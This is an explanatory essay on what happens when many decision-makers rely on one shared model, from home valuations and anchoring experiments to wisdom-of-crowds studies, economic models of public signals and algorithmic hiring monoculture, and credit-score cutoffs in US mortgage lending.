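# When many people rely on one AI system's judgment: evidence from credit scores, home values, rents, rankings and AI assistants

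## Anchoring on a shared estimate, and why shared errors do not cancel

In several markets, many people who must each make their own judgment consult the same model first. US mortgage lenders look up a credit score, homeowners an online valuation, landlords a recommended rent, and employers a hiring test result. More recently, people have begun to bring all sorts of questions to AI assistants, general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model's number, ranking or answer becomes the reference point from which people form their own view. Most of the basic theory about the effects of sharing a reference point comes from psychology, statistics and economics, and predates AI assistants.

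Suppose a website estimates that a house is worth $400,000. The seller sees the estimate and asks for $405,000, while the buyer sees it and thinks $395,000 would be a fair offer. The lender, who has to decide whether the house is worth enough to secure the loan, also sees it and finds nothing odd in a price of $400,000. Agreement among three parties with different interests would normally be good evidence of what the house is worth. But if the house is really worth $370,000 because the basement floods, which the seller knows but the website has no data on, then all three have relied on the same mistaken estimate, and their agreement adds almost no further evidence of the house's value.

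### Two reasons to stay close to a number

The buyer and the lender are not necessarily gullible, since one reason to follow an estimate is that it is good. Suppose the buyer's own guesses are typically off by $40,000 and the website's by $20,000, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance (the average squared error), which gives the website 80% of the weight. A buyer who did this would change their own estimate by 80 cents for every dollar the website's estimate changed. A person's reliance on a model is this ratio of the change in their decision to the change in the model's output, and high reliance is not in itself a sign of bias.

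The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. In the classic demonstration, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the difference. They had no reason to think the wheel carried information about the United Nations, so the whole 20-point difference was bias.

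Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* describes a later explanation by Strack and Mussweiler, that the number changes which facts come to mind. Under this explanation, a buyer who has just read a high estimate notices the new kitchen, while one who has read a low estimate notices the damp. Both mechanisms may well contribute.

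Experts anchor too, and on houses. Northcraft and Neale (1987), whose experiment Plous (1993) describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, let dozens of estate agents tour one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. The agents had twenty minutes in the house and a ten-page packet with everything they would normally use to value it, including recent sales nearby. The packets for a given house were identical except for the listing price, which the experimenters set at one of four levels, from about 11% below the house's appraised value to about 11% above it. Among other things, the agents then estimated the appraised value and named the lowest offer they would accept if they were selling. These are their mean answers for a house that had been appraised at $135,000:

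| Listing price in the packet | Estimated appraisal | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

From the lowest listing price to the highest, the agents' estimated appraisal rose by $14,550, or about 49 cents for each extra dollar of listing price. Nearly all of that rise came between the listing prices of $119,900 and $129,900. Above that, appraisals rose by only about 10 cents per dollar. The results for the cheaper house were similar. When the experimenters asked the agents for their top three considerations, only one in ten mentioned the listing price.

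Unlike a spin of the wheel, a listing price can carry information about a house's value. Sellers who ask for more often have better houses, so an agent who relies on the asking price may be making a reasonable inference. The Tucson experiment is therefore strong evidence that professionals rely on a number in front of them, and that few of them report doing so, but weaker evidence that this reliance was irrational. Data on online valuations are similarly ambiguous, because the estimate is informative and people have good reason to use it.

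Anchoring has held up well as a laboratory finding. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants, and ten replicated consistently. Anchoring was one of the ten, according to *Ok Google*, a later study that reused the same materials. Participants guessed quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was far too large or far too small. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten reviewed the whole literature and found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations across 2,601 measured effects. That is large by the standards of psychology, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

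Anchoring has limits. Schley and Weingarten found a weak effect or none for incidental numbers, which people happen to see without comparing anything to them. A published home value is not incidental, since it is meant for comparison. But *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports an effect on prices when people imagined buying and none when they really bought. This makes it harder to apply the laboratory results to markets, so how far real house prices follow a published estimate has to be tested with market data. Whether language models themselves anchor seems to depend on the set-up. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tried 2,430 variants of a test and got results ranging from strong anchoring to its reverse.

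### Why averaging works, and what correlation does to it

People who follow a shared number make similar errors, whether they follow it out of bias or good sense. Their reason for following it therefore matters less to the group than one might expect, because a group's accuracy depends on its members making different errors.

Each judge's estimate is the truth plus an error. We assume for now that the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and that each has variance σ². If the errors are unrelated, the average of N judges' estimates has error variance σ²/N. For example, if a hundred buyers are each off by about $40,000, their average is off by only about $4,000, because the high guesses offset the low ones.

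Now let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the degree to which the two err on the same cases in the same direction. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the mean = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as judges join. The first does not. To see how much independent judgment the group really contains, ask how many unrelated judges would have an average with the same variance. Setting σ²/n equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

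n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

With 100 judges and ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the hundred count as about 4.8 independent judges. A correlation of 0.2 is common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting errors, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between human forecasters. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 in this example, but never exceeds it.

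| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The average of those hundred buyers is off by about $18,200 at ρ = 0.2, compared with $4,000 when they were independent. A million more buyers would reduce that error by about $350. This is dangerous in practice because the shared part of the error moves all the estimates together, so it cannot be seen in their spread. An observer who assumed the hundred estimates were independent and calculated the usual margin of error from their spread would get about $3,600, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

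Modest reliance on a shared source is enough to produce a correlation this large. Suppose each buyer gives one third of the weight to the website and two thirds to a private view, and that the two are equally accurate (off by $40,000) and independent. The shared part then contributes (1/3)² = 1/9 of the original variance to each buyer's error and the private part (2/3)² = 4/9, so the shared fraction, ρ, is (1/9)/(5/9) = 0.2. Using the website reduces the typical individual error from $40,000 to about $30,000, but it raises the typical error of the hundred buyers' average from $4,000 to about $13,600. Economists have developed more general models of when a shared source helps or hurts a group.

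Correlation in this sense still leaves room for luck. The shared error may be upward on one house and downward on the next, and a lender with a thousand loans can hope that these errors balance out over the portfolio. A constant bias is worse. If every judge is too high by an amount b on top of the random errors, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N],

and N does not appear in the first term at all. If the website overvalues every house with a bad basement by $30,000 and all the buyers adopt its figure, then the average of ten buyers is $30,000 too high, and so is the average of ten thousand. A lender with many such loans has the same error in all of them.

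### Seeing other people's answers

A shared number can also come from other people. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see one another's estimates. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of twelve answered factual questions whose exact answers few would know, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times in a row. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for some questions, all twelve estimates for others, and nothing about the others' answers for the rest. They earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers, and nothing for agreeing with one another.

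The groups' first estimates were fairly accurate when combined with a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large guesses. On a question about the number of murders, where the true answer was 198, a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary mean to 838, but the geometric mean was 174. When students could then see other estimates, the spread within their groups fell sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. With feedback, a range built outwards from the middle estimate had to include about one more estimate on each side before it contained the true answer. The students in these groups also became more confident.

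In the same journal, Farrell objected that the individual students had in fact become more accurate, and had earned more, after seeing the others' answers. That is true, and Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted it. Their answer rests on an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

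Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and two people guess $380,000 and $430,000. In thousands of dollars, their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. The variance of the two guesses is 625. The average guess, 405, has a squared error of 25, which is 650 − 625. If the two people then talk and both settle on 405, the average individual squared error drops from 650 to 25 and the variance drops to zero. Both guesses are now closer to the true value, but the group's average is as wrong as before. A third person who later sees them agree and mistakes the agreement for certainty is worse off than if they had seen the two original guesses.

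The experiment does not show that social influence makes a crowd's average worse. If anything, the average improved a little among the students who saw the group's mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to an accident of the design. The mean they showed students was usually too high and the typical guess was too low, so the two errors partly offset each other. Social influence did narrow the spread of guesses, which outsiders use to judge how far to trust a group, though it did so less on easier questions. The mean of twelve students also included some of what each of them knew, whereas a model's estimate may include nothing known by the people looking at it, even if it may be more accurate than any of their own guesses.

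In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that rational people can end up ignoring what they know, in a process now called an information cascade. For example, suppose buyers view a house one after another, and each either bids or walks away. The house is as likely to be a good buy as a bad one, each buyer's inspection is right 70% of the time, and each buyer sees what the earlier ones did but not what they found. The first buyer follows the inspection. The second does too, because the first buyer's choice can at most balance the second's own inspection. If both walked away, the third should walk away even after a good inspection, because two bad inspections outweigh one good one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same two bad inspections, and also walks away, as does everyone after that. If the house is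 a good buy, the first two inspections are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both right with probability 49%. Otherwise the evidence is even and the third buyer is in the same position as the first. Buyers therefore end up repeating the wrong choice 9 times in 58, or about 16% of the time, however long the queue is, whereas a majority vote of a hundred inspections would almost never be wrong.

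A published estimate can have the same effect as those first two buyers. It is a public signal, meaning information that everyone sees. If it is credible enough to outweigh any one person's inspection, everyone will sensibly follow it, and the price will not reflect what anyone learned from their own inspection.

### Three different harms

Discussions of people relying on one model tend to run together three harms that need different evidence and different cures.

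Shared error is the most familiar harm. When a model is wrong about a case, everyone who uses it is wrong in the same direction. If a hundred lenders make separate mistakes, a good borrower whom one of them turns down can try another, but if all hundred use the same score and it is too low, they will all turn the borrower down. Researchers call the use of the same model, or very similar ones, by many decision-makers a monoculture, and its opposite a polyculture. A more accurate model reduces this harm, and so does a second model if its errors are different. A model from a different supplier may still make the same errors.

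When the seller stays silent about the basement, private information is lost, meaning something that one person knows and the shared source does not contain. This can happen even when the model is right on average and better than any of its users. Improving the model may not help, because the better it gets, the less reason people have to look in the basement or act on what they find. To detect the loss, a researcher has to find out what people knew and whether it still affected what they did, because the model's accuracy record does not show this.

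Coordinated behaviour can harm others even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose most landlords in a city charge the rents recommended by the same software, and it correctly calculates what tenants will pay if no landlord undercuts the rest. The landlords lose no information that matters to them, and the recommended rents are accurate in the sense that flats let at those prices. Tenants still pay more than they would if the landlords competed, and a more precise calculation could raise their rents further.

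## How a more accurate shared source can leave the group worse off

When the buyers in the earlier example gave a third of the weight to a website's estimate, each of them became more accurate, but their average became less accurate. In some economic models, everyone ends up worse off after sensible people gain access to a new source and use it in their own interest. In one of these models, people want to stay close to each other's judgments, and in another, firms compete for the same job candidates.

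### People who want to be right and also to agree

A stock analyst wants an accurate forecast but may also want to stay close to other analysts' forecasts. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people with both motives. Each person i chooses a number aᵢ, putting weight 1−r on being close to an unknown true value θ and weight r on being close to the others' choices, with r between 0 and 1.

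Everyone sees the same public signal, y, which equals θ plus an error. Each person also has a private signal, xᵢ, which equals θ plus an error of their own. All the errors are independent. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by its error variance, and we write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of each private one. A person who only wanted to be right would weight the two signals by precision, which gives the estimate

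Eᵢ(θ) = (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β).

A person who also wants to agree chooses a mixture of this estimate and the average choice they expect from the group, ā:

aᵢ = (1−r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā).

To find ā, suppose everyone puts weight w on the public signal and 1−w on their private one. In a large group the private errors cancel, so ā = wy + (1−w)θ. Person i knows y and can only estimate θ, so they expect an average of wy + (1−w)Eᵢ(θ). Substituting this into the previous equation gives

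aᵢ = rw·y + (1−rw)Eᵢ(θ).

The private signal enters this only through Eᵢ(θ), where it has weight β/(α+β). Its total weight is therefore (1−rw)β/(α+β), and this has to equal the 1−w we started with. Solving for w gives

w = α/(α + β(1−r)).

People treat their private signal as if its precision were β(1−r) rather than β, because the public signal is both evidence about the truth and the one thing they know everybody else has seen. With r = 0.8, α = 1 and β = 20, people give the public signal 20% of the weight, while a person who cared only about the truth would give it less than 5%.

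Morris and Shin set up the wish to agree as a zero-sum contest, in which anyone who gets closer to the group than average gains exactly what others lose. These gains and losses cancel across the group, so its welfare depends only on how far people are from the truth. Each person's expected squared error is w²/α + (1−w)²/β, and putting in the value of w gives

welfare = −(α + β(1−r)²)/(α + β(1−r))².

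The table shows the effect of improving the public signal when r = 0.8 and β = 20. The last column gives what the squared error would be if people weighted the signals by precision alone.

| Public precision α | Weight on public signal | Expected squared error | Error with precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| 2.4 | 37.5% | 0.078 | 0.045 |
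| 12 | 75% | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.036 | 0.025 |

Adding a weak public signal raises the error from 0.050 to 0.072, and improving the signal to a precision of 2.4 raises the error further. The group does better than with no public signal only when the precision is above 12. Everyone in the model is rational and knows how precise the signal is, and each person would do worse by relying on it less if the others did not change.

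The harm is greater if the group's average is what matters, as it might be for a market price. At α = 1, the public signal's error contributes 0.040 of the 0.072, and adding more people doesn't reduce that part. Morris and Shin also worked out that the average of n people is most accurate when each person weights their private signal as if it were n times as precise. With a hundred people and equally precise public and private signals, the public signal should get about 1% of the weight. A person who only wants to be right gives it 50%, so people can rely on it too much in this way even if they have no wish to agree with each other.

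### Does the harm need unusual conditions?

Many readers took the result as an argument for central banks to publish less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper, accepted the mathematics and denied that it supported this conclusion. Making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare only if

α/β < (2r−1)(1−r).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 3/4. The harm can therefore occur only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal and people care more about agreeing than about being right. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does.

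The factor of eight applies to small improvements in an existing public signal. Adding a public signal where there was none does harm whenever α < β(2r−1). At r = 0.8, that means any signal less than 60% as precise as a private one. Because r is below 1, a public signal at least as precise as people's own information is always better than none. A website with half a buyer's typical error, like the one in the first example, is four times as precise as the buyer, so in this model publishing its estimate would make the buyers individually more accurate whatever the value of r.

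Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, but questioned whether the errors in private and public information are independent. A flawed conventional wisdom may affect both what people believe privately and what the central bank publishes. In their example, people's private signals share an error, and one of the bank's two sources contains the same error. The bank can publish the best combination of the two sources or only the one without the shared error. If r = 0.5 and the two sources are equally accurate, the combination has half the error variance of the source without the shared error. Yet people's expected squared error is 0.389 when the bank publishes the combination, compared with 0.347 when it publishes that source alone.

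Most of this difference would remain if people had no wish to agree (r = 0), when the two figures would be 0.375 and 0.333. A less accurate source can be more useful if it errs on different cases from the people using it. Svensson had already argued that the result depends on how strongly the shared error affects the bank. If the bank in effect averages many private signals, the shared error affects its source half as strongly, and publishing the combination is better.

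Another objection to Morris and Shin's model is that it treats coordination as a zero-sum contest, when agreement often has real value. In *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2005) worked out how much agreement a group should want. Relying on a public signal makes the group's average less stable but brings people's choices closer together. Whether the group benefits overall depends on how much each kind of variation harms it. In Morris and Shin's model, the best degree of coordination is zero, so any wish to agree is excessive.

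Investment can be the opposite case. Suppose a firm earns more from investing when other firms invest too. Each firm ignores how its own investment benefits the others, so firms coordinate too little. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, the best degree of coordination is exactly twice what firms choose, and more precise public information always helps. The same reliance on a shared signal can therefore be too high among traders trying to guess each other's bids and too low among firms deciding whether to build for a common standard. Which applies depends on whether anyone benefits from the agreement itself.

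### Two firms hiring from one pool

In the next model, harm can arise even if no one wishes to agree. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Any given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows that value. Each firm chooses between a ranking by its own human evaluator and a ranking by an algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

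Take three candidates, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. To describe how rankings go wrong, we can use the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ. Let φ be 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts A first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. These are the average values of a firm's hire, before it knows whether it will go first:

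| | Rival uses own evaluator | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets a hire worth 1.233 on average, compared with 1.241 if both had kept their evaluators. The total value of the two hires falls from 2.483 to 2.466. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

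When both firms use the algorithm, the average hire of the firm that goes first improves from 1.429 to 1.466, but that of the firm that goes second drops from 1.054 to 1.000. If the second firm had kept its own evaluator, its average would still have fallen to 1.032, because a rival with a better list leaves A behind less often. The rest of the drop comes from sharing the list, and the second firm would have done better with a separate evaluator, even a slightly less accurate one. A second evaluator finds A 73% of the time after the first firm's own evaluator has missed A, whereas the algorithm ranks A second only 68% of the time when it has failed to rank A first.

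The total is highest, at about 2.50, when only one firm uses the algorithm. So the algorithm itself is an improvement, and the damage comes from both firms having the same list. But neither firm wants to be the one without it.

In this example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm puts A first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by keeping its own evaluator. Above it, the firms do better with the shared list than with two independent evaluators.

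Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists for evaluators of any accuracy if two conditions hold. A second firm must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and it must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well by adopting it or keeping its own evaluator. When both firms use the algorithm, they therefore do no better than a firm that keeps its evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that firm would do better if its rival went back to a less accurate evaluator. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a strict reason to adopt it, but they still do worse than if both had kept their evaluators.

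Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates ranked by their true values plus noise, if the noise has a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, however, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the second firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate independent one. They left open whether the conditions hold for normal noise with more than three candidates.

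The harm never occurs in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking. In this model, each place on the list is filled by a random draw from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Because the second place is a fresh draw, a second firm gains nothing from a separate list and does best with the most accurate one available.

The known losses are mostly small. In the example above, the shared algorithm lowers total value by 0.7%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with normal noise where the loss is about 4%, and one with three firms where the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. These percentages can mislead because a bad hire may cost a firm more than they produce. If some candidates have negative value, the total can be positive with separate evaluators and negative with the shared algorithm.

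### Many firms and many applicants

Two firms can correct each other's mistakes only once. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to a market with many firms, where applicants also have preferences about where they work. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and the outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they got. In the model's stable matching, every firm has the same minimum score. Applicants get an offer from every firm that scores them above this minimum, and take the one they like most.

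If the firms share one score, an applicant gets a job only if that score is high enough. If the firms score independently, an applicant needs just one score above the minimum, so only their best score matters. With many firms, almost every applicant's best score is too high by about the same amount. In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, true values lie between 0 and 1 and each score has an error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. One such error has a standard deviation of 0.29, while the largest of 25 averages about 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Ranking applicants by their best score is then almost the same as ranking them by true value.

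Peng and Garg proved that when firms score applicants independently, they hire almost exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even if every individual score is poor. When firms share a score, the error in who gets hired stays the same however many firms there are. A shared algorithm can therefore be much more accurate than each firm's own evaluation and still produce worse hires overall.

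That result depends heavily on large errors being rare. A sequel, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024), shows that the conclusion reverses when errors are long-tailed, meaning that a few scores are wildly wrong. Almost every applicant's best score is then a large overestimate by some firm, and its size has little to do with the applicant. As the number of firms grows, independent scoring comes close to filling the jobs at random, so a shared score that carries any information eventually does better. With exponentially distributed errors, an intermediate case, adding firms makes little difference. The choice between one score and many therefore depends on how often evaluators make extreme mistakes, which an average error rate does not reveal.

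A shared score has mixed effects on applicants. The same number of people go without a job under shared and independent scoring, because the number of jobs is fixed. A shared score leaves out more people who deserved a job, but those who pass it pass it everywhere, so in the model they all get their first choice. It also removes the advantage that independent scoring gives to people who can send more applications, each of which is another chance at a high score. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if firms could combine their separate evaluations into one score, it might do at least as well as keeping them apart.

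### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, bounded it for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. In an equilibrium, no firm would gain by switching rankings. The price of anarchy is the total value under the best possible choice of rankings, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. They proved that this ratio is at most 2, so in equilibrium, firms that each pursue their own interest together obtain at least half of the best possible total.

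The proof compares the candidates each firm would hire under the best arrangement with those still available when its turn comes in the equilibrium. If at least half of their value has already gone to earlier firms, the equilibrium hires include that half. Otherwise, more than half is still available. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would have used under the best arrangement and, on average, get at least its share of what remains. Since no firm would gain by switching, the firms must already be doing at least as well.

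The proof assumes that each candidate is worth the same to every firm and never less than zero, which rules out the example where the total turned negative. It also assumes that errors in different rankings are independent, and that every ranking is what Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos call stochastically consistent. This means that when the places of all other candidates are fixed, the remaining two are at least as likely to be in the correct order as in the reverse. The Mallows model above satisfies this last condition, as do rankings based on true values plus independent normal or Laplace noise.

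A ranking that systematically marks down good candidates from one group can violate the condition that the correct order is at least as likely as the reverse. If there is no limit on how severely it violates this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the correct order is always at least 1−δ times as likely as the reverse, the best possible total is at most 1 + 1/(1−δ)² times the actual total. For δ = 0.2, this limit is about 2.56, so the actual total is at least 39% of the best possible, compared with 50% when the condition holds.

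The limit of 2 cannot be lowered, because some cases come arbitrarily close to it. Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a case with n firms and 2ⁿ candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another slightly less, and the rest nothing. Firms can choose between two shared rankings. The first always puts the best candidate at the top and orders everyone else at random. The second puts both good candidates somewhere in the top n places. The firms hire only one good candidate between them if they all use the first ranking, and both if they all use the second. But when all of them use the first, no firm will switch on its own, because the chance of finding the second good candidate is worth slightly less than the chance of choosing first and getting the best one.

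In that case, though, every firm also uses the same list in the better outcome. The case shows how badly firms can choose between sources, but not that replacing private evaluators with a shared algorithm can halve the value of firms' hires. Kleinberg and colleagues describe their result as reassuring. Under their assumptions it rules out a collapse, but it still allows a market to lose 40% of the value of its hires.

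### What happens to private information

These models differ in what people can do with their own knowledge. In Morris and Shin's model, everyone receives a free private signal and uses it, but gives it too little weight. At α = 20 in the table above, that weight is only 17%. Morris and Shin note that if private information took money or effort to get, people would have less reason to get it once they had a public signal. The welfare formula holds β, the precision of the private signal, fixed, so it leaves out the further loss this would cause.

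In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a firm must use either the algorithm or its own evaluator and cannot average the two. Kleinberg and colleagues allow more sources, but each firm still chooses one. They also let a firm depart from its list when its turn to hire comes, and show that it has no reason to do so if only the ranking distinguishes the candidates beforehand. By contrast, an employer that interviews the top five candidates on the algorithm's list may choose differently from its rival because of what it learns in the interviews.

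Peng and Garg compare firms that have only a shared score with firms that have only private information about applicants. The firms in their comparison also take their scores at face value. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) concerns firms that share a ranking but take their rivals into account when choosing whom to interview, and then make offers to everyone who passes. Hiring outcomes can be far better under this approach than when every firm works down the list from the top.

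All of these models assume that people would use their private information to make better judgments, but the seller with the flooded basement gains by keeping quiet about it.

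## Credit scores in US mortgage lending

A mortgage lender can find out things about a loan that the applicant's credit score doesn't include. A loan officer might learn in an interview that the applicant's job is at risk, or notice that the appraiser has valued the house too high. But this takes time, and a lender that sells the loan may get little in return. The buyer cannot verify what the loan officer learned, so the price of the loan depends on recorded facts such as the credit score. US mortgages are therefore a good place to look for the loss of this private information and the damage that loss does.

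### How one score became the standard

For decades, US mortgage lenders have used the FICO score, which comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation. It ranks people by how likely they are to have trouble with credit, from a single missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The score depends on a person's credit history, including the types of credit they use and how much they owe, but not on their income or assets (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*). Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) hold these histories, run Fair Isaac's software on them and sell the scores. A mortgage can last thirty years, so lenders use the score well beyond the two years it is meant for. Researchers at Freddie Mac found that its predictive power was about a quarter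 lower over three to five years.

Freddie Mac and its larger rival, Fannie Mae, did much to make the score a standard. The US government set up both companies to buy mortgages from lenders. They bundle the mortgages into securities and sell these to investors, a process called securitization. According to Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, the companies' research had shown that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders setting out three levels of review. Applicants above 660 needed only a basic check. Lenders had to examine every aspect of an applicant's credit history if the score was between 620 and 660. If it was below 620, they had to make "a particularly detailed review" and treat the score as a strong sign that the applicant would not repay, unless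 there were extenuating circumstances.

Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs. According to an account by Poon that Bubb and Kaufman cite, it had little choice because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. A company that ignored the score while its rival used it would get the loans its rival rejected, so the score could spread even among buyers who doubted it.

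The two companies did not refuse loans to borrowers with scores below 620, but their contracts required lenders to follow the guidelines. They also built the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used to assess applications, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. If the software approved an application, the review usually ended there. If it referred the application, a person might collect more documents, ask about a recent loss of income or interview the applicant. Private investors who bought mortgages often required lenders to use the same software. The difference between a score of 619 and 620 could therefore determine whether a person looked closely at an application, even when a private investor bought the loan.

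### The dispute over 620

Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 620 are almost equally risky. If lenders and investors treated them alike, the number of loans and the share that default would change smoothly as scores rose past 620. In a regression-discontinuity design, researchers fit one curve to the data below a cutoff and another to the data above it, then measure the gap between the curves at the cutoff. If nothing else changes there, the gap measures the effect of being just above the cutoff rather than just below it.

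Keys and colleagues (2010) applied this design to more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. All were subprime loans, which cost more and mostly go to riskier borrowers, and lenders had sold them all to private investors. The main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. More than twice as many of these loans went to borrowers just above 620 as to those just below it. Borrowers just above 620 should have defaulted very slightly less often than those just below, but their default rate within two years was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average of 5%. Interest rates, loan size relative to house value and average neighbourhood income were all about the same for both groups.

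Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization had made lenders careless. In their account, investors used a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell loans above it more easily and had less reason to look for problems that would cost someone else money. The number of loans with full documentation doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but they found no significant difference in default rates there. This gives their account some support, because the paperwork for these loans already covered income and assets, which left less for a careless lender to miss.

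Bubb and Kaufman argued that lenders had taken the cutoff directly from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines. A lender might change its behaviour at such a cutoff even if it kept every loan, because a careful check has a fixed cost. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and catches one in five of the applicants who would default, and each default costs the lender $50,000. The check saves, on average, $10,000 times the applicant's probability of default, so it is worth making only if that probability is above 10%. Of 100 applicants just on the risky side of the cutoff, about ten would default. The check catches two of them, leaving eight defaults among 98 loans, or 8.2%. Just on the safe side, the lender skips the check and makes all 100 loans, of which ten default. The number of loans and the default rate therefore both jump as the score rises past the cutoff, even though the lender is sensibly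 protecting its own money.

To separate the two explanations, one needs to know whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans just above 620. The main dataset in the original study could not show this, because it contained only loans that lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans that lenders had kept. These are their results for loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, counting a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 61 days behind within three years:

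| Credit score cutoff | Default rate just below | Change in default rate at the cutoff | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

Defaults jumped at both cutoffs, but the share of loans sold hardly changed. A companion paper, *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011), showed that defaults also jumped at 620 among loans that lenders had kept. The cutoff already affected lending between 1997 and 2000, and its effect grew steadily until at least 2010, even though the private market for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008.

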